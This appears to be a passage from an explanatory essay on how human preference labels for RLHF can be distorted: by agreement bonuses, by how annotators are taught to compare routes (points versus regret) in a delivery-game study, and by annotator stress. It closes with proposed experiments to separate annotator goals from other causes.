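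Paying for accuracy is also harder with preference labels, because most pairs have no answer key. A developer can pay annotators a bonus for agreeing with reference labels, if it has them, or with each other. But a bonus for agreeing with each other can reward careful annotators for repeating their colleagues' bias. Suppose the bonus depends on agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague, and 70% of colleagues prefer a confident but inaccurate answer to an accurate one. An annotator who has checked the facts would earn the bonus 30% of the time by choosing the accurate answer and 70% of the time by choosing the inaccurate one.

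Image labelling has definite right answers, so its results may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot responses. But the evidence from preference labelling is consistent with those results, since the Skywork annotators produced much more useful labels when they had notes and fact-checking tools.

### Teaching people to match the algorithm

A developer can also try to change how people turn a judgement into a choice. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The researchers first taught them how the game awards points, so that everyone knew the goal, then tried to change how they compared routes.

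Most RLHF algorithms assume that people prefer the route with more points, a quantity called partial return. People may instead judge how good the driver's decisions were. The measure for this is regret, the number of points that each decision gives up compared with the best available one:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the most the driver can expect to score from position $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the most they can expect after making move $a_t$ there.

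Suppose each move costs one point, a coin is worth one and reaching the goal is worth 50. The vehicle starts six moves from the goal. One route takes three moves towards the goal and scores −3. The other collects two coins in three moves and scores −1, but ends nine moves from the goal. An annotator who compares points will tend to choose the coins, while one who compares decisions will choose the direct route, because it leads to a final score of 44 and the detour leads to 40 at best. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of comparison will misinterpret a sensible label.

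Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards comparing routes by points or by regret. They displayed one of the two beside each route, trained people to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question. Control groups saw the ordinary version. In the table, "yes" in the fourth column means the change in labels was statistically significant.

| Change | Intended basis for comparison | People in each group (changed, control) | Labels moved as intended? | Learned rewards improved? |
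|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Points | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10, 10 | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Points | 9, 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
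| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the figures worked even though nobody told participants to use them. However, a developer can't do this, because it would need to know the reward function it is trying to learn. Training is more practical, but the training groups also saw a reworded question, so their results reflect both changes.

Rewording alone had a small effect. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with an element of chance, ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers had designed this wording to draw attention to both the points scored and the vehicle's final position. It did not significantly move labels towards a comparison of paths on those two measures,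 but it did move them towards regret. A developer who rewords a question should test how the new wording affects labels.

Training people to use regret did not carry over to a different game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired participants, who reported more trouble focusing than those trained to add up points. The participants trained on regret also had less room to improve, because the control group's choices already fitted regret quite well. That fit is a problem for the many algorithms built on the assumption that people compare points.

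The groups had only nine or ten people each, and the significance tests compared individual labels even though labels from the same person aren't independent. One or two unusual participants could therefore have influenced the results more than the tests allow for. The last column is even less certain because it reflects the researchers' reading of graphs, not a significance test. In one case, the learned rewards seemed to improve although the labels had not moved as intended. In another, people followed their training to compare points, but the rewards got worse. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the points-based model itself, and making annotators conform to a model's assumptions doesn't help if those assumptions are poor.

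Developers who train chatbots usually treat an answer as a single step, which makes points and regret equivalent. The difference should matter more for AI agents that work through many steps. If an agent takes a reckless shortcut and nothing goes wrong, the wording of the question could affect whether the annotator rewards the good outcome or penalizes the bad decision.

### Strain as a shared influence

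The experiments on instructions changed the task and left the annotators' condition alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress or distress also changes which answers annotators prefer. They call a lasting change in an annotator's emotions, attention or self-control during the work a rater state shift. If $s$ is the annotator's state, the probability of preferring answer A becomes

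$$p_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\big)$$

The reward model never sees the state. It learns from the average over all the states in which people gave labels:

$$\bar{p}(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[p_s(A \succ B)\big]$$

Suppose rested annotators choose an emotionally validating answer over a more measured one 50% of the time, while strained annotators choose it 70% of the time. If a quarter of the labels come from strained annotators, the validating answer is chosen $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.7 = 55\%$ of the time overall. Policy training could then amplify this small preference.

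Psychological strain could affect preference labels in two ways. Annotators may still feel the effects of disturbing material when they move from safety labelling to preference ranking at the same contractor, or they may encounter such material while ranking answers. Reported working conditions give the first possibility some support. Laux and colleagues cite a 2023 press report that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI safety system. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less from preference ranking. Evidence that annotators suffer also doesn't show that their preferences change in a particular direction.

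The paper makes five predictions with minimum effect sizes, though only companies with private data could test some of the predictions. It also proposes looking in models' answers for a pattern it calls "survival level emotional authenticity". Such answers would validate the user's feelings early and intensely, and spend much of their length doing so before offering advice or changing direction. Ordinary sentiment measures could miss this pattern because they can rate both a calm therapeutic reply and an immediately validating one as positive.

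Outsiders could look for this pattern in public models, but finding it would reveal little about the cause. Even rested annotators may like warm answers, the developer's instructions may ask for empathy, or users may have given a thumbs-up to answers that validated them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim to infer how any particular model was trained.

The annotators' records would be much more informative. An auditor would need to know who gave each label and when, in order to compare each person's labels over time. The auditor would also need to know what material annotators had seen earlier, how long they had been working, when they took breaks, and how heavy their workload was. The contractor's records of how it assigned tasks matter too, because if it gives people harder pairs late in the day, a change in their choices may come from the pairs. Public datasets often include the time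 of each label, but they don't reliably identify annotators and usually lack the rest.

A company could avoid much of this difficulty with an experiment that randomly assigns comparable pairs to the beginning or end of a shift, or to sessions before or after distressing work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,600 independent labels in each condition. That is a small number for a developer that collects tens of thousands, though repeated labels from the same people would raise the number needed.

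### Separating goals from other causes

Labels can change even when annotators' goals don't. Everyone in the delivery game knew how to score points, yet the figures on the screen and the wording of the question changed which routes they preferred. So a developer can't conclude that annotators who reward confident answers or penalise refusals are pursuing an aim of their own. Some may be, and the ultimatum games make this more plausible, but it is unknown how much of the distortion in preference data comes from annotators' goals.

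To test directly whether annotators' goals change their labels, experimenters could ask them which of two answers they would rather receive, which one the written policy favours, and which one a model should learn to give. The experimenters would tell a randomly chosen half of the annotators that their labels will train a public chatbot. If an annotator correctly identifies the answer the policy favours but labels the other one as better, the annotator has understood the policy, and clearer instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem. If the annotator misidentifies that answer, the developer should revise the policy's wording or the training before suspecting anyone's motives.
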